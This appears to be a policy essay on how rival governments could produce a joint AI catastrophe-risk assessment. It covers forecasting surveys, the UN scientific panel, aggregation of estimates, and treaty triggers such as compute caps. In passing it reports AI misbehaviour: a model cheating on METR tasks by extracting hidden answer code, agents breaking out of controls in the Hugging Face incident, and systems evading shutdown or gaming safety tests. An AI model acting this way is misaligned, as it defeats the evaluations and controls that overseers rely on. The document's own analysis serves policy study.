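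Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are much higher when the bar for a catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. With a catastrophe defined by examples such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 per cent chance of causing one within five years. A government could therefore find respectable research to support either an alarming or a reassuring estimate.

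In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel estimated when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The superforecasters' lower estimate of catastrophe therefore seems to rest on what they expect to happen after the technology arrives, which the breakdown covers in its rows on safeguards and containment, rather than on a later arrival date. Some of the panel's optimists thought that deaths on this scale would most plausibly involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role.

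The speed of progress still affects the estimates, which roughly doubled when the institute asked both groups to assume rapid progress. One result also suggests that the panel has been expecting too little progress. Experts predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI system could complete 80 per cent of the time would be one that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. A model called Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. This supports the alarmed side on capability, but it is little evidence of whether safeguards will fail.

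The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if all the experts agreed on a central estimate, there would still be a wide band of uncertainty around it.

### How far discussion moved people

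The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to bring people who disagreed about the risk closer to agreement, as a joint assessment would have to do. The institute had subject experts and superforecasters debate in teams and offered prizes for accuracy. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the two groups were expected to converge but mostly didn't.

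One explanation was that the participants had not engaged deeply enough with the other side. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive debate, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about the danger to debate whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. By the end, participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap.

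The institute also looked for evidence that might settle the disagreement by 2030. One of the strongest candidates was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said that such a demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one. Even so, the institute expected that learning whether this had happened by 2030 would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups. Most of their disagreement was about the decades after 2030.

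The two camps were closer over a longer horizon than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. The sceptics were more doubtful that disaster would happen this century than that it could ever happen.

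These surveys and debates predate the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents got past their controls without anyone directing them to. This resembles part of what the sceptics asked to see, but breaking out of a test is still some way short of surviving against people trying to switch the system off.

### Three scores for one model

A finding by METR would settle less if the two sides disagreed about how to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The score depended on what METR did with such attempts:

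| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

There is a case for counting cheating as failure, counting it as success, or leaving it out. Counting it as failure measures the work the model did within the rules, but when a model breaks into its own test, this hides a skill that matters for loss of control. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving it out removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

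METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other test results supplied by OpenAI and the general trend in AI. A foreign government would have to take that judgement largely on trust. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review.

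People can also interpret the model's misbehaviour in different ways. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to hide it. A sceptic could reasonably see the same clean record as proof that the safeguards worked, so more data of that kind could widen the disagreement.

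### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people cannot agree to disagree. If two people start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, they may then receive different private evidence about an event. If both update correctly and their new estimates of the event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

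The proof starts with M, the smallest set of possible situations that the two people commonly know to contain the true one. The first person's evidence divides M into pieces. Her estimate must be the same number, *q*, in every piece, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event across M is an average over those pieces, so it is also *q*. The second person's evidence divides M differently, but the same argument shows that the probability across M is his estimate, *r*. Since they share a prior, this probability is the same for both of them, so *q* = *r*.

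In practice, the leader and the follower might reach agreement by exchanging estimates. Suppose both begin with a 20 per cent chance that a new type of AI is uncontrollable, which is odds of 1 to 4. The leader runs a secret test and gets a result three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so its estimate rises to 43 per cent. The follower's separate test gives a result half as likely if the danger is real, so its estimate falls to 11 per cent. If both announce these figures honestly, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and combine it with its own. Both then arrive at 27 per cent without describing their tests (own arithmetic).

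If the follower instead begins at 5 per cent, the same evidence brings it to about 7 per cent while the leader ends at 27, and neither has made a mistake. The theorem assumes a common prior, but governments have no record of earlier superintelligences from which to derive one, so they start from different histories and different theories of what intelligence can do. A government may not even have a single prior, because its military, scientists and economic ministries can each hold a different one.

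States also have reasons to misreport their risk estimates. In Gan's example, a state stops gaining from a secret programme when it puts the risk above 34 per cent. Each government would therefore want its rival to believe the risk is higher than that, whatever it believes itself. A government that wanted to avoid limits would announce a low figure instead. Each knows the other has these motives and discounts what it hears, so announcing a figure no longer conveys the evidence behind it. Publishing the test results would help, but the rival might also learn from them how to build the system.

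Dishonesty can't fully explain the disagreement. The forecasters in the 2023 debate had no state secrets to protect and no rival to mislead, yet their final estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100. Different starting assumptions are the more likely cause, and inspectors can't verify those. Averaging the two governments' estimates would at least produce a common figure, though possibly one that neither believed.

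### Evidence, values and proof

Two governments that want different limits may disagree about the evidence, what they value, or how much proof should be required before they act. More research mainly helps with disagreements about the evidence. Better tests can narrow estimates of what AI systems can do, and attempts to break safeguards can show how often those safeguards fail. Research would help less with events after 2030, which have few close precedents. It also takes time, so the systems studied may be out of date when the results arrive.

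People who agree completely about the odds can still disagree over values. Half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcomes, but they split almost evenly on which pace of development would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. Some may expect slower progress to be no safer, while others may accept the danger for the sake of cures and growth.

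Governments must also judge how bad it would be to live under a rival's dominance. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues note. Someone could make that argument while accepting a very high estimate of the risk. Researchers can describe what dominance might involve, but their findings can't determine how much danger a government should accept to avoid it.

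A remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, illustrates the dispute about proof. He called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). One official might think that a 10 per cent guess is more than enough to act on, while another might refuse to restrict a major industry because of a number that nobody can test.

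The cautious official can also argue from the lower estimate. The superforecasters' median of a 0.1 per cent chance by 2030 of losing a tenth of about 8.2 billion people equals some 820,000 expected deaths (own arithmetic), and governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller losses. The other official can reply that nobody can test the 0.1 per cent either, and that a rule of acting on every untestable danger would justify almost any restriction. Delaying limits is dangerous if the first convincing proof is the catastrophe itself, but early limits could postpone useful medicines for a danger that never materialises.

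The two sides also place the burden of proof differently. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The sceptics in the 2023 debate wanted a demonstration of danger. Continued uncertainty would therefore keep the ban in place under the Statement's standard but let development continue under the sceptics'. A state that takes the sceptics' position will probably be less willing to accept intrusive monitoring.

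Negotiators could find out which disagreement they face by asking each government what it would do if it were certain the risk was 10 per cent. A government that would still refuse any limits is weighing the outcomes differently. One that would accept them is asking for better proof, and the two sides could try to agree in advance on which test results would be sufficient proof.

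## Producing a joint assessment that rivals will accept

Governments that agree on which test results would count as proof still need someone to gather the results and write a conclusion that both sides will accept. The three main ways to organise this work differ most in who approves the final text.

In a negotiated text, scientists write and governments approve the wording. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists write long technical chapters and government delegates then go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. In an independent synthesis, governments can comment but the experts decide what to print. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* works this way. More than 100 experts contributed, with Bengio as chair, and advisers nominated by countries could criticise the drafts but not veto them. In numerical elicitation,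 each expert gives a probability for a closely defined event, usually before and after a discussion, and a formula combines the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels are an example.

| | Negotiated text | Independent synthesis | Numerical elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word | Governments, with authors present | The chair and writers | Whoever sets the question and the formula |
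| How uncertainty appears | Words with fixed probability ranges | Descriptions of evidence and disagreement | A spread of probabilities |
| Likely failure | Vague wording | Governments ignore it | A precise figure built on shaded guesses |

Governments find a report harder to disown once they have approved it, but an approved report may contain little that any of them objected to. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, thinks the bodies that produce such reports lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

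### Choosing the members

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest existing body to a global assessor. The General Assembly set its rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, both as candidates and after appointment. They produce one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when needed, and may not prescribe policy.

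The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, whose members were all chosen from more than 2,600 candidates.

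The state with the most computing power has therefore rejected the body that is supposed to inform it. Although the United States and China dominate AI computing, they hold only four of the panel's 40 seats between them. Geographical balance gives the panel standing with countries that would suffer from a catastrophe without having built the technology, but it does less to win over the American and Chinese governments, whose restraint matters most.

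An assessment designed for the leader and the follower might instead have equal numbers of experts from each and a third group from elsewhere. The two governments could choose the third group by each striking names from a long list, as parties to an arbitration often do. Either government could still fill its own delegation with officials who repeat its position, so the experts would need some protection from their employers. Members of the UN panel promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

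Experts from AI companies pose a similar problem. Joelle Barral, a UN panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). She may well be right, but her employer would also benefit from a calmer debate. Excluding people like her would remove a conflict of interest, but the panel would also lose some of its best-informed members.

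### Which evidence the assessors can see

IPCC authors work mainly from published science, but much of the best evidence about frontier AI is inside companies, which mostly design their own safety tests. Government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share, according to the July preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). In September Guterres encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, dpa-AFX reported, but the panel's terms of reference give it no power to demand documents.

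National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced systems, often before release, could fill part of the gap. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) asks whether information that might help foreign institutes is commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or endanger national security. Under this proposal, institutes would share information that clearly raises neither concern, withhold information that raises either, and decide uncertain cases separately.

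| Share by default | Decide case by case | Hold back for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and for managing risk | Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Test results before a model's release |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after release | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Detailed test methods | Model weights and trade secrets |
| Lessons on running an institute | Early safety research | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

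A joint assessment most needs risk estimates, which are in the middle column. Thurnherr worries that an estimate of how much a model could help with a particular attack might encourage someone to steal the model. Detailed test methods are also harder to share because they can teach people how to draw out dangerous abilities. Standards for estimating risk are easier to share. Thurnherr argues that each country may want to choose its own risk limit, but that countries can still use evidence to discuss how likely an event is.

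The proposal was for a network of institutes founded without China, and rivals would probably share less than its members. Sharing results from unreleased models would give the earliest warning, but it would also reveal how far ahead the leader is, which could make both sides speed up development. The two governments might start by agreeing on common definitions of incidents and repeating each other's tests on models already on the market. They would learn to interpret evidence in the same way, but they would learn nothing about a secret programme. Checking that the reported results are genuine is a separate problem.

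Institutes can also share too much. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which every institute adopts the same method and makes the same mistake. Two rival institutes that reach the same result by different methods provide stronger evidence than ten that run the same software.

### What the UN panel has said so far

The panel produced its preliminary report quickly, finishing about three months after it first met in March 2026. In that time it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

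The report warns that risk management is falling behind AI's capabilities and that the gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes loss of control and misuse by novices in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. Developers lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. This weakens the evidence for any assessment, since a system may pass a safety test only because it recognised the test.

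The report gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or when one might happen. It uses words such as "may" and "likely" without attaching probabilities to them. The panel does not object to expert surveys in general, since it quotes one in its economics chapter that put AI's contribution to American productivity growth at roughly 1.2 per cent a year by 2030. Forecasts of catastrophe do deserve more caution, partly because they vary so widely. But a minister who read the whole report would not learn whether the members thought the danger was closer to 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent.

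The panel lists examples of questions it cannot yet answer confidently. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological and chemical weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Loss of control is not on the list, although the evidence for its likelihood is at least as thin. The panel also reads its non-military mandate strictly and leaves out chemical and biological risks where they concern military use. Its assessment would therefore not cover a state weapons programme that used AI.

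*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that the report defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who build them. Salvaggio sees this omission as a political choice made in an apparent bid for neutrality. The objection is fair to the definition but less fair to the whole report, which notes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

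The report also relies on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for several findings, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time it arrives. Bengio has a leading role in both documents, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its session starting that September, so the experts will be writing for governments that can change or end their mandate.

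### Putting uncertainty into words

Assessors can avoid false precision without being vague. The IPCC gives its terms fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scale would work poorly for AI catastrophe. If the leader's experts put the risk at 2 per cent and the follower's at 20, both governments could sign a text that called it "unlikely" and still disagree by a factor of ten. In Gan's example, a state gains by cheating when the risk is below 34 per cent, and "unlikely" covers almost all of that range. Risks of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent are both "exceptionally unlikely", but the first implies a hundred times as many expected deaths. An AI scale would need several narrow bands below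 10 per cent.

The IPCC also states its confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. It normally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence. Under that convention, an assessment might give no probability for an AI catastrophe. A joint assessment could instead say, for example, "5 to 20 per cent, low confidence". Governments would then at least know what the experts believed and how little evidence they had for it.

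Bengio distinguishes between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face break-in applies this distinction by separating what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. Rivals may find it easier to agree on the facts, and that agreement would hold even if they later disagreed about forecasts.

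### Why states may shade their estimates

Whether a government overstates or understates the risk depends on how the estimate will be used. Suppose a high estimate would freeze both countries' programmes. The leader might report a higher risk than its experts believe in order to keep its lead, while the follower might report a lower one so that it could keep catching up.

These motives can reverse. If a high estimate meant the leader had to slow down first or admit inspectors to its laboratories, the leader would prefer a low estimate and the follower a high one. Assessors therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that leaders always exaggerate.

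The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that an interested party can still convey some information, but only roughly. In a simple version of their model, the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and the leader wants everyone to believe a figure 10 points too high. It can then credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 30 per cent. Listeners infer an average risk of 15 per cent from "below" and 65 from "above". If the true risk is exactly 30, the leader would like them to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers "below" when the risk is lower than 30 and "above" when it is higher. If it wanted to inflate the figure by 25 points or more, nothing it said would be credible (own arithmetic).

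Real governments would not know the size of each other's bias, which makes the problem worse. The result still suggests asking them for broad bands and the evidence behind their estimates, because a precise percentage from a government with a stake in the outcome adds little information.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose five governments honestly report risks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The mean is 15.4 per cent, and the median, or middle figure, is 10 per cent.

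| What happens | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five report honestly | 15.4% | 10% |
| The highest reporter says 90 instead of 40 | 25.4% | 10% |
| The middle reporter says 1 instead of 10 | 13.6% | 5% |
| The middle reporter and the one above it both say 1 | 9.8% | 2% |
| Two more governments join and report 2 each | 11.6% | 5% |

The median protects against a government at one end that exaggerates further in the same direction. If the government at 40 per cent reports 90 instead, the mean rises by ten points but the median stays the same. A government that only wants the published figure to be as close as possible to its honest estimate has no reason to lie. If its estimate is the middle one, an honest report makes that estimate the published figure. If its estimate is higher or lower, a false report can only leave the median where it is or move it further away.

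But a government that wants a low figure whatever the truth can lower the median by reporting a number below it instead, as the middle reporter does. One government can shift the median only as far as the next report, here from 10 to 5. Two can shift it further, and three of the five could set it wherever they liked. The median also doesn't help if someone adds friendly governments to the group, or if all five governments rely on the same mistaken study.

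One possible compromise is a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. It gives 11.7 per cent for the honest reports and does not change when the highest reporter says 90 per cent. When the middle reporter says 1 per cent, it falls to 9 per cent, which is a smaller drop than the median shows. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 10.3 per cent here. That would be risky among rivals, because a single report near zero has a large effect. If the lowest government said 0.001 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the result would fall to 2.4 per cent (own arithmetic).

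Whatever formula they use, the assessors should publish all five estimates. If these were estimates of the risk from a lone programme in Gan's example, only the government that estimated 40 per cent would have a self-interested reason to comply. The others would still gain by cheating, even if they all came to accept the median of 10 per cent.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Comparing forecasts with later events can keep forecasters honest. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes a risk is 20 per cent expects a score of 0.16 for saying so and 0.18 for saying 5 per cent, and so has a reason to report the higher figure.

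Forecasters of human extinction could lose points only for putting the risk too high, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. They would therefore be safest forecasting a risk of zero, whatever they believed.

Survival is also weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one group of experts gives a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2050, another gives 20 per cent, and no catastrophe occurs. The first group gave this outcome a 98 per cent chance and the second gave it 80 per cent, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by only 55 to 45 (own arithmetic).

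Assessors can score forecasts about the next year or two, such as when a system will pass a certain test or whether an agent will escape from a test environment, and give more weight to the more accurate forecasters. This would expose careless forecasters and discourage wild claims. But someone who predicts the speed of progress well may be poor at predicting whether safeguards will hold. Near-term results are also weak evidence about later decades, where most of the disagreement in the 2023 debate lay.

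Governments could also exploit the scoring. A state might forecast honestly for three years to build a good record, then skew the one estimate that would limit its programme. It might also delay publishing a result from its own laboratory until the relevant question had closed.

### Dissent and government approval

When IPCC governments can't reach consensus on a report, the rules allow differing views to be explained and, on request, recorded. The UN panel describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, but does not say who disagreed about what. This approach helps 40 people finish a document in three months, but it would help rival governments less, because they need to know what the members disagreed about.

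A dissent is useful if the expert names the step in the estimate they reject, gives an alternative figure and says what evidence would change that figure. Two experts may reach the same figure because one thinks dangerous systems will arrive later and the other thinks people could contain them, but different evidence would prove each of them wrong. Anonymity would protect experts who contradict their government's position, but it would also make it harder to notice that one government's experts always agree.

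Line-by-line approval commits governments to the text but lets each one veto any sentence. In 2014 governments removed figures from an IPCC summary that showed emissions for groups of countries at different income levels. The material stayed in the longer report, which governments accept as a whole rather than line by line. An AI assessment could divide control the same way. Governments would approve a short summary, the experts would control the chapters and the spread of estimates, and everyone could compare the two.

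Governments could also approve the method before anyone knew the answer. The leader and the follower would agree on the question, the experts and the formula, and commit to accepting the resulting figure. Neither could then bargain over the result, although a government that disliked it could still withdraw.

### Keeping it current

The IPCC takes several years to complete a full round of reports, and the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals report at least every four years. Either pace would be far too slow for AI. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, by the time the next annual report came out, leading systems could complete tasks about three to eight times as long as those in the previous one (own arithmetic).

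The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can use thematic briefs to respond to specific events. It released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in two months after OpenAI publicly linked the attack to its own agents. The panel published the brief unedited so that it would be ready for world leaders meeting in New York. A joint assessment could combine a yearly report with a rule requiring a new estimate within weeks of certain events, such as an agent escaping from a test.

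The rules would also have to settle what happens if governments can't agree on an update. If the old estimate stays in force, a state that likes it can block a new one indefinitely. Letting the estimate lapse would instead allow a state that dislikes it to end it by refusing to renew it. A safer default would be for the experts' new estimate to take effect unless both governments objected.

### Signs of capture or dilution

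The easiest sign to check is a difference between the experts' draft and the approved summary. Numbers may disappear, "likely" may become "possible", or a finding about one country's laboratories may become a remark about the whole industry. Readers can spot these changes only if the assessors publish both texts, so refusing to publish the draft should also arouse suspicion.

The assessment's scope may shrink before drafting starts. A committee that leaves out military systems, unreleased models or the conduct of companies can produce an accurate report that covers much less of the danger. Salvaggio's method of comparing successive definitions of AI would help outsiders notice such changes.

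Capture can also push an estimate up. If the leading country's experts all raise their risk estimates when its lead is greatest, and can't point to a new test or incident, they may be trying to halt the race while their country is ahead. A follower's experts would be similarly suspect if they became less worried as their country caught up. Outsiders should check how closely the estimates follow nationality and whether they shift when government policy does. Experts from one country may honestly agree because they trained together and read the same papers, so the timing of a change is better evidence of capture than the agreement is.

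Money and access are easier to trace. The UN panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Assessors who depended on one government's grants, or on test results from the companies they were judging, would have reason to avoid offending that government or those companies. An estimate that stayed the same through a year of serious incidents and new test results would also be suspicious, unless the assessors could explain why the new evidence had cancelled out.

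## Turning an assessment into obligations

Two governments that accept a joint risk estimate still need a rule based on facts that inspectors can check. Inspectors can count chips, read test results or confirm that an AI agent broke into another company's computers, but they cannot observe a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A trigger is an observable condition that activates an obligation, such as a duty to stop training.

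To choose a trigger, the parties have to decide how much risk they will tolerate. They then need a risk model, meaning the chain of assumptions that leads from evidence to an estimate, to work out which activities would exceed it. Suppose the leader and the follower will tolerate a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe from any one training run, and their assessors produce these invented figures:

| Size of training run | Chance that it leads to a catastrophe |
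|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.05% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.4% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2% |

The two states would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. But twenty runs at the cap would carry a combined risk of about 1 per cent, so a limit on each run doesn't limit the total. The cap would also weaken with time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, after two years a run at the cap could achieve what took nine times as much computing at the start. Its risk would be close to 0.4 per cent (own arithmetic). Both states would still be obeying the rule, but it would no longer hold the risk to the level they had agreed.

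### What can set off an obligation

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can dispute it | How a state can game it | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed probability | Experts' judgement of the danger | Any government with its own experts | Shade its estimate | Between one assessment and the next |
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Few people, once the parties agree how to count | Split up training or use better methods | Within a year or two |
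| Tested capability | What a system did in a test | Developers and testers, over the method | Hide abilities or submit a weaker system | Whenever systems outgrow the test |
| Incidents | Failures that have happened | The state held responsible | Conceal them or call them ordinary faults | Slowly, though more use means more incidents |
| Graded levels | A mixture of the above | Either state, at every boundary | Stay just below the next level | One level at a time |

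A probability trigger follows the assessment most directly and can reflect any kind of evidence, but it gives governments more to gain from slightly misreporting their estimates. Suppose a halt begins when the median estimate reaches 10 per cent. In the earlier example of five governments, the one with the middle estimate could prevent the halt by reporting 9 per cent instead of 10. Without a threshold, the same lie would lower the published figure by one point and change little else. An agreed probability is probably more useful as a reason to revise other limits than as a limit itself.

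Compute is easier to check before anything dangerous exists, because a developer has to assemble the chips first. But the same amount of computing achieves more each year. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to postpone superintelligence, cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same paper, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself.

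Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training based on what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. A capability trigger therefore tends to be met only after the dangerous system exists, when the parties have to control its use as well as any further training. Whether a system meets the trigger may also depend on the scoring. With a trigger set at a 24-hour time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold or far above it, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

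Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed checkpoints that activate when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. An independent evaluator inside the laboratory would look for these capabilities, as The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains. A Chinese standards committee's safety framework lists similar dangers, including models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public, so a treaty trigger modelled on them would miss a powerful system that its developer kept for internal use.

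Incident triggers don't depend on forecasts, and the Hugging Face break-in would probably have set one off. But they give a state a reason to hide its accidents. If a state loses 10 units from a halt and a hidden incident has a 30 per cent chance of being discovered, the extra penalty for hiding it must exceed about 23 units before the state does better by reporting it (own arithmetic). Incident triggers also can't prevent a catastrophe that happens without smaller failures first.

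### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have written a full draft treaty that relies mainly on limiting compute. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a system beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then have to establish only the size of the training run, not the developer's intentions.

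| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report of code, data and size; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; approved methods only |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

A technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

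The ceiling is lower than the compute used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they call their numbers best guesses. They treat even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable, but they don't derive the ceiling from that figure. If a government's experts put the risk at 0.1 per cent, the draft has no method for calculating how much higher the ceiling should be.

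To make the ceiling enforceable, the draft requires states to register their chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a cluster below the registration limit would be slow. States would have 120 days to find their clusters and submit a register of locations, types, quantities and any available serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

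The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise allow more capable systems to be trained under the same compute ceiling. At the threefold annual rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about 15 months from now would match what 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today (own arithmetic). The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose systems, training across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. Research for a particular use, such as drug discovery, could continue.

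This boundary would be harder to police than a chip count, since a better way to train a medical model may also improve a general one. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. One of their precedents is the American doctrine that some nuclear information is "born secret" even when private citizens produce it. Courts have never settled whether that doctrine is constitutional. Checking compliance with the restrictions would depend partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

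Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they sketch a path in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
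4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.
6. Governments allow its development under continued safeguards.

The sketch has no dates or triggers for moving from one stage to the next. A joint assessment could supply them. The two governments might agree, for instance, to begin the third stage once their assessors found that an AI system could copy itself and resist shutdown. But the longer a full agreement takes, the more chips spread and the more time states have to build secret facilities.

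An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would control revisions. It would decide by consensus, so either member could veto changes proposed by the technical body. In an emergency, the body's director-general could lower the ceiling at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council could also amend the treaty without a vote of the other parties, though they could all attend a review conference every three years.

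### Response levels in place of a red line

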